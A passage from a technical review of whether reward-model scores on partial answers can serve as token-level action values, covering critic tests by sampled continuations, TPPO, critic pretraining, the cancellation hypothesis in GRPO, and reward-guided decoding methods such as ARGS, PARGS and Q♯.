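The other paper, *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024), gives an example in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 1,000 answers to a request for help stealing from a bank account. A reward model based on Mistral 7B scored each answer at token 256 and at the end. The best answer, a refusal, scored 2.92 early and 8.19 at the end, while one that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and −0.50. Sun and colleagues also calculated the correlations between early and final scores separately within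 each of 100 prompts and again found them positive.

### Why both results can hold

Little of the gap between the studies' results is explained by the fact that Nikulkov compares scores with preference labels while the others compare them with the model's own final score. The Llama baseline ranks 92.6 percent of pairs correctly from full outputs and 51.1 percent from half outputs, so its two rankings can agree on at most 58.5 percent of pairs, a Kendall coefficient of 0.17. For the best of the seven baselines, the highest possible coefficient is 0.34, still below the 0.42 that the DeBERTa model reached after a single block.

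How each model was queried is a better explanation. Nikulkov's numbers come from positions where the output layer was not trained. The DeBERTa model's score always comes from the position used in training, and only the input text gets shorter. Its scores may therefore be sensible ratings of the fragments as they stand. A fragment that insults the user will usually belong to a bad answer, so such ratings will correlate with final scores even if they aren't forecasts of those scores.

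Pooling answers from different prompts may also inflate the correlation. Suppose three quarters of the variance in scores comes from the prompt and the rest from the answer. Partial scores would then have a pooled correlation of 0.75 with the final scores even if they held no information about which answer to a prompt is better. *Poolwise* (2026) found that replacing one wrong prompt with another, while keeping the answer fixed, moved the score about as much as changing the answer. These prompt effects have little to do with human judgments of quality. A prompt's average score correlated with its average human rating at only 0.22 to 0.31 on the HelpSteer dataset, and at 0.09 or less on Reddit posts.

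Nikulkov's test avoids this problem because both answers in a pair share a prompt. Sun and colleagues also avoid it because they applied their formula within single prompts. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* uses the same formula, but it is unclear whether it avoids the problem. The wording suggests one calculation over all 50 prompts, though the paper never defines the N in the formula.

The third explanation is shared text, and it certainly applies to the later blocks. After three blocks, the partial answer has 96 of at most 128 tokens. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, offer a simple model of this effect. If each token adds an independent random amount to the score, all with the same variance, the correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L tokens is

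√(τ / L).

For a 128-token answer, this gives 0.50, 0.71 and 0.87 after one, two and three blocks. The measured 0.51 after the first block is about what shared text alone would produce. Many of the "final" answers were probably also cut off at the 128-token limit, in which case the test compared one fragment with a slightly longer one.

Sun and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with Nikulkov's, because their reward model is left-to-right and their correlations are within prompts. They submitted the prompt and the partial answer to the reward model but don't specify whether they added an end marker. Their answers also range from refusals to criminal advice, so they are easier to tell apart than the answers in most preference pairs. An answer that finishes before the cut has identical partial and final scores, which raises the correlation if the calculation includes such answers.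 None of these studies compared scores with and without an end marker on the same model and the same answers. That experiment would take little compute and would show how much of the disagreement comes from the end marker.

### Rejecting weak answers early

Sun and colleagues wanted the correlation for a practical purpose. Best-of-N decoding writes N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score, which wastes most of the computation. Their alternative, speculative rejection, works as follows:

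1. Start so many answers that they would soon exhaust the GPU's memory.
2. When memory is nearly full, score all the partial answers and drop a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, such as half.
3. Continue the others, and repeat the cut whenever memory runs short again.
4. Return the finished answer with the highest score.

In one setting, speculative rejection on a single GPU reached a reward for which Best-of-N would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, its outputs won against those of Best-of-120 66 percent of the time on average over three language models, compared with 63 percent for Best-of-3840. On one of the three, Mistral 7B, speculative rejection did worse than Best-of-3840, winning 69 percent of the time compared with 76 percent.

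This is good evidence that partial scores contain usable information about answers to the same prompt, but dropping the worst half can work well even with imprecise scores. Suppose partial and final scores follow a normal distribution with a correlation of only 0.5. The best of 1,000 answers will typically be 3.2 standard deviations above average, and its partial score will be in the top half about 97 percent of the time. The same partial scores put two random answers in the right order only 67 percent of the time. A policy gradient needs this finer comparison between prefixes that differ by one token.

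Cheshmi and colleagues applied the same idea to mathematical reasoning with process reward models, which normally score a solution at the end of each step. Their method generates the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of the next step for every candidate, scores these fragments, and completes only the top quarter. The end-of-step score correlated at about 0.78 with the score after 32 tokens and at more than 0.9 with the score after 64. In a separate test with two reward models, the score halfway through a step explained 63 percent of the variance in the end-of-step score for one model and 72 percent for the other.

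The "final" score here is the score for the completed step, so the partial score only has to predict as far as the end of that step, not the end of the solution. The reward models were also trained on partial solutions, though not on partial steps. These correlations therefore offer little support for using a model trained only on complete answers to score partial outputs.

Even over this distance, early rejection can lower accuracy, although Cheshmi and colleagues write in their abstract that it saves computation "without degrading final performance". With Llama 3.2 3B, four candidates and a cut after 32 tokens, accuracy on the Math-500 benchmark fell from 46.2 to 39.6 percent. With 64 candidates and a cut after 64 tokens, the loss was only 0.3 points. Qwen 2.5 3B often improved, which Cheshmi and colleagues attribute to its long exploratory solutions, where early cuts make room for better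 candidates.

They also prove a bound on the risk of discarding the best of N candidates,

(N − 1) exp(−Δ² / 4σ²),

where Δ is the smallest gap in expected partial score between the best candidate and any other, and σ measures the noise. The proof assumes that expected partial scores rank candidates in the same order as expected final scores. For an ordinary reward model, that is exactly what is in doubt. The bound is also loose, since with 64 candidates it falls below 5 percent only when the gap is more than 5.3 times σ.

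### One final score is not an expected reward

All of these tests compare a prefix score with the outcome of a single continuation, whereas an action value is an average over continuations. A score that exactly equals the action value can therefore do badly on them. In the two-token example, the correct action values are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, but their correlation with the final rewards is only 0.14 because nearly all the variation comes from the second token. In a pairwise test between an answer starting with A and one starting with B, the correct values always rank B higher. Since A1 beats B and A2 loses to it, they are right 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing.

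Midpoint accuracy near 50 percent therefore does not by itself show that a reward model scores partial outputs poorly. It counts against Nikulkov's baselines because other models were much more accurate on the same half-answers.

Conversely, a high correlation can make a reward model look more useful than it is. Suppose the values of a large set of prefixes have a standard deviation of 2 points, and at each prefix the policy chooses between two equally likely tokens, one worth 0.1 points more than the other. A reward model gets the value of every prefix exactly right but always swaps the values of the two tokens. Its scores after the new token still have a correlation of 0.999 with the true action values, but every expected update has the wrong sign.

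None of these studies compares different next tokens after the same prefix. Nikulkov's pairs are separate answers that may diverge from the first word, and the correlations mix prefixes with different histories. A proper test of the shortcut would fix a prefix, add each of several next tokens, and have the current policy finish each version many times. The average rewards would estimate the action values, and if the shortcut works, the reward model's scores should rank the tokens in the same order. Researchers already use sampled continuations this way to train process reward models. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial solution as the probability that its final answer will be correct, and learns that probability from a limited number of continuations.

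## Direct measurement: trained critics against sampled continuations

Unlike an ordinary reward model, a critic is trained to predict final rewards from partial answers. If critics did this well, there would be no need to use a reward model's prefix scores as action values. Several groups have checked critics by sampling many continuations from the same prefix, mostly on mathematics problems, where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Standard critics were surprisingly bad at identifying which parts of an answer helped.

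### The Monte Carlo test

The test has four steps:

1. Stop an answer at some prefix.
2. Let the current policy finish it n times, with fresh random choices each time.
3. Average the final rewards.
4. Compare this average with the critic's estimate.

The average is an unbiased estimate of the state value, and therefore also of the action value of the token that completed the prefix. With rewards of 0 and 1, the state value is the probability p that a continuation succeeds, and the standard error of the estimate is

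√(p(1 − p) / n).

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.177 for 8 continuations, 0.044 for 128 and 0.031 for 256. For a reward model's scores, the variance of the score replaces p(1 − p) in the formula.

With 128 continuations from each prefix, a 20 percent success rate is easy to distinguish from an 80 percent one. A token's advantage is much harder to measure because it is a change in success rate between nearby prefixes, which may be tiny. The errors of the two estimates combine, which raises the standard error of the difference to about 0.0625 near p = 0.5. If the success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.52, it takes about 5,000 continuations from each prefix to reduce the standard error to half the size of the change.

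### Standard critics and the direction of change

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the TPPO algorithm, ran a large version of this test on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base. At five points in training, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 64 problems. They stopped each answer at nine places, from 10 to 90 percent of its length, and sampled 128 continuations from each place. Testing both ordinary PPO and TPPO took about 5.9 million continuations.

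They then checked whether the critic's estimate rose when the sampled success rate rose between neighboring stopping points. The PPO critic got the direction right 50.34 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 percent at the last. In one answer, the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution cut the sampled success rate by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

Even a perfect critic would score well below 100 percent on this test, because sampling noise can reverse the measured direction of a change. If the true success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.52, a perfect critic would agree with the measured direction only about 63 percent of the time. The noise moves every critic's score toward 50 percent, so the test understates the differences between good and bad critics.

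The critic could have scored the final 45.91 percent without learning anything false. True changes in value average to zero, but rises and falls need not be equally common, since an answer might gain a little in most segments and lose a lot in one. A critic whose estimates tended to drift downward would then score below 50 percent even if those estimates carried no information about the problem. The stopping points can also be hundreds of tokens apart, so the test doesn't measure accuracy for single tokens, which is presumably no better.

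By 2024, researchers had already found that value networks in reasoning tasks barely beat a random baseline when comparing alternative next steps. When they replaced the value network with averages over sampled continuations, the policy did consistently better than with PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, and training took as little as a third of the wall-clock time.

### Are prefixes a proper state space?

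Given results like these, one might object that partial texts are not proper states. Reinforcement learning theory requires a state to contain everything about the past that matters for the future, and a half-written sentence seems too incomplete to meet that requirement.

But the full prefix meets the requirement, because the policy chooses the next token from the prefix alone and the reward depends only on the finished text. The Monte Carlo test works for the same reason, since sampling continuations requires only the prefix and the policy. The objection would apply to a critic that received only the last few words or a lossy summary of the text.

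The value of a prefix is hard to estimate. Almost every long prefix occurs only once in training, so a critic can't average several outcomes for the same prefix and must generalize from other texts. It also gets very little information per answer. For an 8,000-token answer, the critic trains on 8,000 prefixes that all have the same target, 0 or 1, although their true values may differ widely.

Some researchers respond by giving up on values for individual tokens. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues attribute PPO's trouble to unstable credit assignment over long chains of reasoning and to the critic's memory use, and they apply PPO at the sequence level instead. This avoids the estimation problem but doesn't show that token-level values are undefined.

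### Starting the critic from a reward model

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) examined how the usual practice of starting the critic with prefix scores affects models that write long chains of thought. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using PPO with λ = 0.95 in its generalized advantage estimates. Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell.

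The critic's estimates were too low early in an answer and rose as the answer went on. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's training, which used only the end-of-sequence token, so that earlier, less complete text tends to get lower scores. The rising estimates made the advantages of early tokens too high, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that this led the policy to favor those tokens and write shorter answers.

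That explanation is incomplete, because an error shared by every possible next token cancels in the policy gradient. The harm comes from the end-of-sequence token, as with other prefix scores that rise along an answer. Suppose the estimate is too low by c for each remaining token. With 1,000 tokens to go and λ = 0.95, an ordinary token gets an undeserved bonus of about 20c, while ending the answer immediately gets a bonus of 1,000c. That bonus can outweigh the reward the policy may lose by stopping before it reaches a correct answer.

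To fix this, they trained the critic before the policy. They froze the policy, sampled answers from it, and fit the critic to the final rewards until its error stopped falling. After this pretraining, the answers no longer collapsed. They also set λ to 1 in the critic's training targets, because with λ = 0.95 almost none of the final reward reaches the targets of early tokens. They kept a lower λ for the policy.

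| Method | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|
| PPO, critic started from a reward model | 5.6% |
| GRPO, no critic | 35.8% |
| Pretrained critic, same λ for critic and policy | 29.4% |
| Pretrained critic, separate λ | 41.9% |

The rise from 5.6 to 29.4 percent on AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, may not be due to pretraining alone. Three of the four benchmark scores for the 29.4 percent run match those of a run with λ = 1 for both critic and policy, so the two may be the same run, in which case λ changed too.

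Pretraining shifted the critic's estimates into the right range and then improved them further. The critic's error fell quickly at first and then slowly, and Yuan and colleagues interpret the slow phase as learning which tokens help. In a separate comparison, AIME scores after 100 steps of reinforcement learning were 20.6 percent with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 percent with 100, and 25.1 percent with 150. The drop at 150 steps may be due to overfitting.

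With the pretrained critic, the policy did best at λ = 0.99. At λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, the policy solved 29.4 percent. Some reliance on the critic's later estimates therefore helped once the critic was reasonably good. An arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient only at λ = 1. At lower values, errors like those that caused the collapse still bias the gradient, contrary to Yuan and colleagues' claim that any value function can be used at any λ without adding bias.

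### Adding up log-odds

A standard critic makes a fresh estimate at every token, and nothing ties neighboring estimates together. Wang and colleagues tie them together with Bayes' rule. When rewards are 0 or 1, the next token is evidence about whether the answer will succeed. Writing logit V for log(V / (1 − V)), the update is

logit V(s_{t+1}) = logit V(s_t) + log [P(a_t | s_t, R = 1) / P(a_t | s_t, R = 0)].

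The fraction is the probability that the token comes next in answers that go on to succeed, divided by the same probability in answers that go on to fail. If these probabilities are 6 and 3 percent, the odds of success double. Doubling the odds changes the value much less when the outcome is already nearly certain. A state value of 0.5 rises to 0.667 as the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, while a state value of 0.9 rises only to 0.947 as the odds go from 9:1 to 18:1.

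Li and colleagues had derived the same update a few months earlier in *OPPO*, along with the approximation

A(s_t, a_t) ≈ V(s_t)(1 − V(s_t)) × log(ratio),

which gives 0.173 in the first case, where the exact advantage is 0.167. They estimate the ratio without a critic, by comparing the token's probability when the prompt includes the correct answer with its ordinary probability. But the ordinary probability covers successful answers as well as failed ones. In the example it is 4.5 percent, so even a flawless estimate of the 6 percent would give a ratio of 1.33 instead of 2, and the value would rise to 0.571 instead of 0.667. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is loosest when success and failure are equally likely, which is also where a token's evidence moves the value most.

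TPPO keeps a critic and changes how it produces its estimates. If f(s_i) is the network's output at position i, a standard critic with outputs between 0 and 1 computes σ(f(s_t)), while TPPO computes

V̂(s_t) = σ(f(s_1) + f(s_2) + … + f(s_t)).

Training still uses only the final outcomes. Each output now affects every later estimate, so its training signal is the sum of the errors at all later positions.

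Bayes' rule does not guarantee that the network learns the true ratios. Any sequence of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 can be written in this cumulative form, so the form does not restrict which such probabilities the network can predict. If the form helps, it must be because small changes are easier to learn than a separate estimate at every token.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training different critics on the same fixed policy.

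| Critic and loss | Direction correct | Direction correct, clearer changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.70% | 51.14% |
| Cumulative, cross-entropy | 52.71% | 53.94% |

The last column includes only changes larger than one standard error. The cumulative critic's 2.01-point lead in the middle column is about 2.2 standard errors if the two results are independent, so it is probably real but small. TPPO assumes rewards of 0 and 1. A score from a preference reward model has no log-odds, so TPPO would need modification to replace prefix scores in training that uses such a model.

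### A small gain in accuracy and a large gain in scores

With eight answers per problem, TPPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks to 41.6 percent, from 34.6 percent with PPO. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 37.5 percent with PPO to 45.9 percent with TPPO. GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.4 and 38.5 percent, slightly above PPO on both models, so PPO's standard critic gave no visible benefit.

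A two-point lead in predicting directions seems too small to explain how much the critic helps, though the lead grew during training to between 3.9 and 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints. Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO got the sign of the *advantage* right more often than PPO, by 15 to 20 points over the same checkpoints, which seems to explain the size of the benefit.

However, nearly all of that second gain seems to come from how the comparison scores the sign of the advantage. The reference advantage is R minus the sampled success rate, so it is exactly zero when every continuation ends the same way as the original answer. A critic's estimate is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so its advantage in these cases is positive or negative, and the comparison counts it as wrong. In all other cases the TPPO critic is automatically right. Its estimates always lie between 0 and 1,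 so its advantage, like the reference advantage, is positive if the answer succeeded and negative if it failed. The measure therefore mostly reflects how many of a policy's prefixes have continuations that all end the same way as the original answer.

Wang and colleagues' counts support this reading. When the outcome is settled at two neighboring stopping points, the sampled success rate is the same at both. The table shows the share of intervals where the rate changed, alongside the gain in advantage signs.

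| Policy updates | Extra intervals with a change, TPPO over PPO (points) | Gain in correct advantage signs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| 300 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 18.9 | 19.4 |

The two columns are almost the same. Each critic judged answers from its own policy, and the PPO policy's answers contained many more settled prefixes. That difference is between the policies, so we can infer little about the critics from it.

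The size of the critic's errors is a better candidate. The main experiments use λ = 1, so a token's advantage is R − V̂(s_t), and the policy update never uses a local change in value as a token's credit. A bad estimate adds noise in proportion to its error, whether the estimate is rising or falling. On AIME answers, TPPO's estimates were closer to the sampled success rates at every position measured, and its policy gradients were smaller during training. A test that checks only the direction of changes in value would miss most of this, because it counts a mistake about a drop of 0.99 the same as a mistake about a rise of 0.01.

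An ablation supports the same conclusion. Switching the standard critic from squared error to cross-entropy improved PPO's results, even though the two versions predicted directions equally badly on the fixed policy. Cross-entropy alone did not match TPPO, and the cumulative critic with squared error deteriorated early in training. Less noisy updates also produce a better policy, which generates the answers for the next update, so a modest improvement can compound over hundreds of updates. The cause of the clear gain in mathematics scores remains uncertain.

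### Showing the critic other answers

A critic for mathematics needs information about the correct answer and about what the policy is likely to write next, but the prefix contains neither. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic other answers to the same problem, along with their rewards. The average of those rewards estimates the value of the prompt, and the answers show what the policy tends to write. The policy never receives these answers or rewards, so it can still be used without them after training.

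The critic's estimate is a baseline, so it must not depend on the token being judged. The additional answers in the critic's input must therefore be independent of that token, given the prefix. If the input included the answer being judged and its reward, the critic could return that reward as its estimate, and every advantage would be zero. A separate answer to the same prompt can also change the estimate, but the change is the same whichever token comes next.

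Manvi and colleagues confirmed the problem by training a critic that received the answer and its reward. Its training error fell to zero, but its estimates on new answers had zero correlation with those of their proper critic. A critic given no extra information reached a correlation of 0.57, and one given only the correct final answer reached 0.70. Knowing what earns a reward helps a critic, but so does predicting what the policy will do, and a reward model has no special information about that.

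For the accuracy test, Manvi and colleagues took 16 answers from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, cut each off at nine points, and sampled eight continuations from each point.

| Part of the answer | Squared error, standard critic | Squared error, critic with other answers |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the middle third, the standard critic did worse than a constant estimate of 0.5, whose squared error can never exceed 0.25. The reference values are noisy because each comes from only eight continuations, but this noise adds at most about 0.03 to the expected squared error, too little to explain the gap between the critics. The sample is small, at 144 prefixes. Each doubling of the number of answers in the critic's input also cut its prediction loss by about 10 percent.

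Manvi and colleagues then trained the policy on 1,024 new answers while keeping the critic fixed. At λ = 0.99, where credit still depends heavily on the final reward, the better critic made little difference on AIME 2025. The policy solved 16.6 percent with it and 17.3 percent with the standard critic. At λ = 0, where credit depends on changes in the critic's estimate, the policy solved 29.3 percent with the better critic but only 11.5 percent with the standard one, barely above the untrained model's 9.5 percent. GRPO reached 19.0 percent.

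This is the clearest evidence of what good values for partial text could offer. Using a prefix score as the action value amounts to the λ = 0 case, which gains the most when the scores are accurate and suffers the most when they are wrong. The comparison with GRPO somewhat favors the new method, because its critic had already trained on a large collection of earlier answers, 32 per problem. The comparison between the two critics is fairer, since both trained on that collection. All of these results come from one small model, and a fixed critic would probably become less accurate as the policy moved further from the one that wrote those answers.

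### Token credit from terminal rewards alone

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage and still works well, so some credit must reach the right tokens without a critic. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how each token's probability changed in a single GRPO update. For nearly half the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction to the answer's advantage. The share of tokens that became more likely was very similar in successful and failed answers.

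The reason is that all tokens share the same network, so an update for one token changes others. If g_k is the gradient of the log-probability of token k and A_k is its advantage, a small update changes the log-probability of token j by an amount proportional to

A_j ‖g_j‖² + Σ_{k≠j} A_k ⟨g_j, g_k⟩.

The first term is the token's own credit, and the sum adds up the influence of every other token in the batch. Cheng and colleagues analyze only the output layer and show that this influence is strong mainly between two occurrences of the same token when the model was unsure of both. The influence contains the factor (1 − p_j)(1 − p_k), where p_j and p_k are the probabilities the model gave the two occurrences. This factor is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0001 when both are 0.99.

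The cancellation hypothesis describes how comparing whole answers can give credit to particular tokens. If "therefore" appears equally often in successful and failed answers, the positive and negative advantages push its probability in opposite directions and largely cancel. A token that appears mostly in successful answers still becomes more likely.

To check whether the credit goes to the right tokens, Cheng and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from just after the chosen token and another 256 from just before it. The difference between the two success rates estimates the token's advantage, but it understates how much better the token is than its alternatives, because the policy often picks the same token again in the second set. They corrected for this by dividing the difference by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For example, if p = 0.9 and the success rates are 0.52 and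 0.50, the difference is 0.02, and dividing it by 0.1 gives 0.20. The alternatives therefore have an average success rate of 0.32.

Tokens that GRPO made more likely had higher sampled values than tokens it made less likely, in both successful and failed answers. The average gap was on the order of 0.001. For a single token at a success rate of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.044 before the correction, which increases it. Only averages over thousands of tokens can reveal a gap this small, so the result describes a tendency and can't identify which tokens mattered in any one answer. It also doesn't show how large the gap would be with perfect credit assignment.

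The gap grew when the batch contained more problems or more answers per problem, as the hypothesis predicts. Keeping all the answers to a problem in the same update, so that their shared tokens can cancel, raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8 to 42.3 percent, but a newer 4-billion-parameter model gained only about one point. When nearly all the answers succeeded or nearly all failed, the gap shrank and sometimes reversed, because the answers offered too little contrast to sort the tokens.

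## Decoding experiments: choosing the next token by prefix score

Reward-guided decoding is a nearly direct test of using a prefix score as the action value, because the decoder uses that score to choose between different next tokens after the same prefix. A language model proposes a few likely tokens, a reward model scores the text with each one added, and the decoder uses those scores to pick one. The language model stays frozen, so a changing policy, critic or learning rate can't confound the result. The score only has to rank the candidates at one prefix, so an error shared by all of them doesn't affect the choice, just as it cancels in the policy gradient.

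### One step of guided decoding

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use an ordinary reward model trained on complete answers. They rate each candidate token a by

log π(a | s_t) + w f(s_{t+1}),

where π is the frozen language model, s_{t+1} is the prefix with a added, and w is a weight. They consider only the k most likely tokens, with k = 10 in their main experiments. The greedy version of ARGS takes the token with the highest total, and another version samples tokens with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the total.

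Suppose the model has written "Many people assume it is Sydney, but" in answer to a question about Australia's capital. With made-up numbers, one step could look like this:

| Candidate | Probability | Log-probability | Prefix score | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Canberra | 0.2 | −1.61 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 1.09 |
| it | 0.1 | −2.30 | 1.1 | −1.20 | −0.65 |

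The greedy version picks "the" at w = 1 and "Canberra" at w = 1.5. The sampling version at w = 1.5 would pick "Canberra" with probability 0.52.

### Ordinary reward models as guides

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on the HH-RLHF dialogue data with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The average reward was 19.56 percent higher than with greedy decoding. That percentage means little, because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. For example, adding ten points to every score would turn a 20 percent rise, from 5 to 6, into a rise of under 7 percent, from 15 to 16.

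The same reward model guided the decoding and scored the results. This is a weakness for measuring whether people would like the answers, but it suits the question of action values, which are forecasts of that model's final score. A bigger problem is that answers were limited to 128 tokens. When an answer hit the limit, the decoder had chosen its last token partly to raise the same score that was then used to evaluate the answer. In a separate comparison on 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer as better or equal 64.33 percent of the time.

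ARGS is still a common baseline, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses it with k = 25 and weights of 0.5 and 1.

Rashid and colleagues proved that training on complete answers leaves prefix scores unconstrained. They also tested how much this matters in practice, in experiments from 2024 (revised in 2025). They kept the ARGS decoding rule but trained the reward model on answer prefixes, a method they called PARGS. The table shows average rewards on Reddit summaries, along with results from the group's 2025 follow-up, which used a newer language model. Standard errors range from 0.14 to 0.33.

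| Method | GPT2-large, 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | −0.11 | 0.98 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 1.46 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | not tested |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | 1.56 |
| Best-completion method | not tested | 2.05 |
| PPO | 2.41 | 2.05 |

In the 2024 test, ARGS closed two thirds of the gap between plain sampling and PPO, so an ordinary reward model's scores on partial summaries were useful, even though the theorem allows them to be useless. PARGS with sampling closed nearly all of the gap, but ARGS is greedy, so it is fairer to compare its score of 1.57 with greedy PARGS's 2.06. That difference is about 1.7 standard errors, assuming the two sets of summaries are independent.

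Both language models are small, and each average covers only 100 summaries. Some of the gain may also come from extra training. When Rashid and colleagues used only as many partial summaries as there were full ones in the original data, PARGS scored 1.64, barely above ARGS. It scored 2.3 or more only when they used 1.5 to 2 times as many partial summaries.

PARGS's advantage over ARGS nearly disappeared in the 2025 test, where PARGS scored 1.56 and ARGS 1.46. In the 2024 paper, the difference on dialogue was 0.09 points and not statistically significant. On UltraFeedback, a more varied set of instructions, PARGS led by 0.20, which was barely significant.

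In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 31.7 to 29.4, while training on prefixes raised it to 33.2. The standard errors are above 3, so these differences could easily be noise.

Rashid and colleagues also asked two people to choose the more promising of two summaries, some complete and some cut short. An ordinary reward model agreed with them on 80 percent of the complete pairs, but on only 50 percent of pairs cut to a quarter of their length, 43 percent of those cut to half, and 50 percent of those cut to three quarters. Each figure comes from at most ten pairs, but the results for the shortened summaries resemble Nikulkov's finding that most ordinary reward models are close to chance halfway through an answer.

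### What should a prefix-trained model predict?

PARGS gives each prefix the label of the full answer it came from. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss at length i is

−log σ(f(first i tokens of y_c) − f(first i tokens of y_r)).

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* trains on expected reward instead. The frozen model writes many complete answers, the reward model scores each one, and a second network V_θ learns to predict the final score R from every prefix along the way. The loss for one answer is

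½ Σ_t (V_θ(s_t) − R)².

Predicting the average reward minimizes squared error, so the network learns the expected reward without being given averages to train on. For unfinished answers, a second version replaces R with the network's average prediction over the possible next tokens.

When the reward was the length of the response, choosing tokens by these predictions gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO did. For helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token control gave little improvement. Sampling several blocks of up to 32 tokens and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward worked much better, though it still fell short of choosing the best of several complete answers. Shorter blocks generally did worse.

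Unlike length, helpfulness is not easy to forecast from partial text. Even on finished test answers, where no forecasting was needed, the trained predictors identified the preferred one 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the reward model that supplied their targets. Blocks also differ more in quality than single tokens do, so choosing between them tolerates more prediction error. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* also relies on blocks.

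PPO's critic is another model of expected reward, and developers usually discard it after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it in Monte Carlo tree search, which explores several possible continuations before choosing each token. On dialogue, the average reward was 1.753 when the critic scored the partial texts and 1.700 when the reward model did. Sampling from the PPO policy without search gave 1.718, so search with the critic did best and search with the reward model did worst, though the differences were small.

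The critic did badly without the search. When Liu and colleagues sampled from the policy's top tokens by the critic's values alone, the average reward fell to 0.895. This method uses the policy's probabilities only to pick the top tokens, so even a model trained on partial text may score single tokens too poorly to choose among them on its own.

Expected reward under the frozen model is also not the ideal target if the decoder will steer every later token. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two branches. The left branch always earns 0.1. On the right, the frozen model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. Controlled Decoding therefore favors the left branch, more strongly as the weight on the values grows, even though a decoder that goes right can then steer toward the reward of 1.

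Q♯ instead learns the KL-regularized soft value, which accounts for the later steering. With a KL weight of 0.1, the soft values are 0.1 for the left branch and 0.70 for the right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Q♯ raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69.1 to 78.4 percent. Controlled Decoding reached 77.8 percent, but its KL divergence from the original model was more than twice as large. On the harder MATH problems, Q♯ reached 27.1 percent, while Controlled Decoding reached 24.9 percent, slightly below the unguided model's 25.4 percent.

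The 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues goes further and trains a prefix's score to equal the reward of its best completion. Training alternates between the usual Bradley-Terry loss on full answers and

½ [f(s_t) − max_a f(s_t with a added)]².

If this second loss is zero everywhere, each prefix has the same score as its best one-token extension, and therefore the same score as the best complete answer that starts with it. The loss takes a maximum over the whole vocabulary, which would normally require one reward-model call per token. The network avoids this by scoring every possible next token at once. This also makes decoding faster. The summary test took 5 minutes, compared with 32 for ARGS.

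The method matched PPO on summaries, with a reward of 2.05. On dialogue it scored 1.80, compared with 1.63 for PARGS, 1.41 for ARGS and 1.92 for PPO. With only 50 prompts, though, the standard errors are close to 0.2. A possible weakness is that taking the maximum selects the token whose score the network overestimates most, and the loss passes that error back to earlier prefixes.

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) want prefix scores to agree with both the final score and human preference. Agreement with the final score, which they call "score consistency", means that if one answer scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They prove that greedy search finds the best answer when the reward model has this property.

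The condition is too strong to be useful. In the two-token example, A1 beats B1, so A must score at least as high as B. But B1 beats A2, so B must also score at least as high as A. The two prefixes must therefore tie, and a greedy search may not choose the one that leads to the best answer. The proof doesn't account for such ties, which would be very common in real text because most openings can lead to both good and bad answers.

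Their method, SP-PRM, only approximates the condition. It starts from inherited labels, as PARGS does, and asks a second, ordinary reward model to compare each pair of prefixes. If the second model disagrees with the label, the pair is dropped. Otherwise the loss is

−(1/H) log σ(f(chosen prefix) − f(rejected prefix)),

where H is the entropy of the second model's predicted preference, a measure of its uncertainty. A gap of one point between its two scores gives the pair a weight of 1.7, and a gap of three points gives 5.2. The filter thus trusts an ordinary reward model's judgment of partial text. Xie and colleagues defend this by reporting that such models agreed with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 on more than 65 percent of partial pairs.

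The filter seems to matter. Xie and colleagues guided greedy ARGS decoding on dialogue with each of three reward models, and GPT-4 compared the answers with unguided ones.

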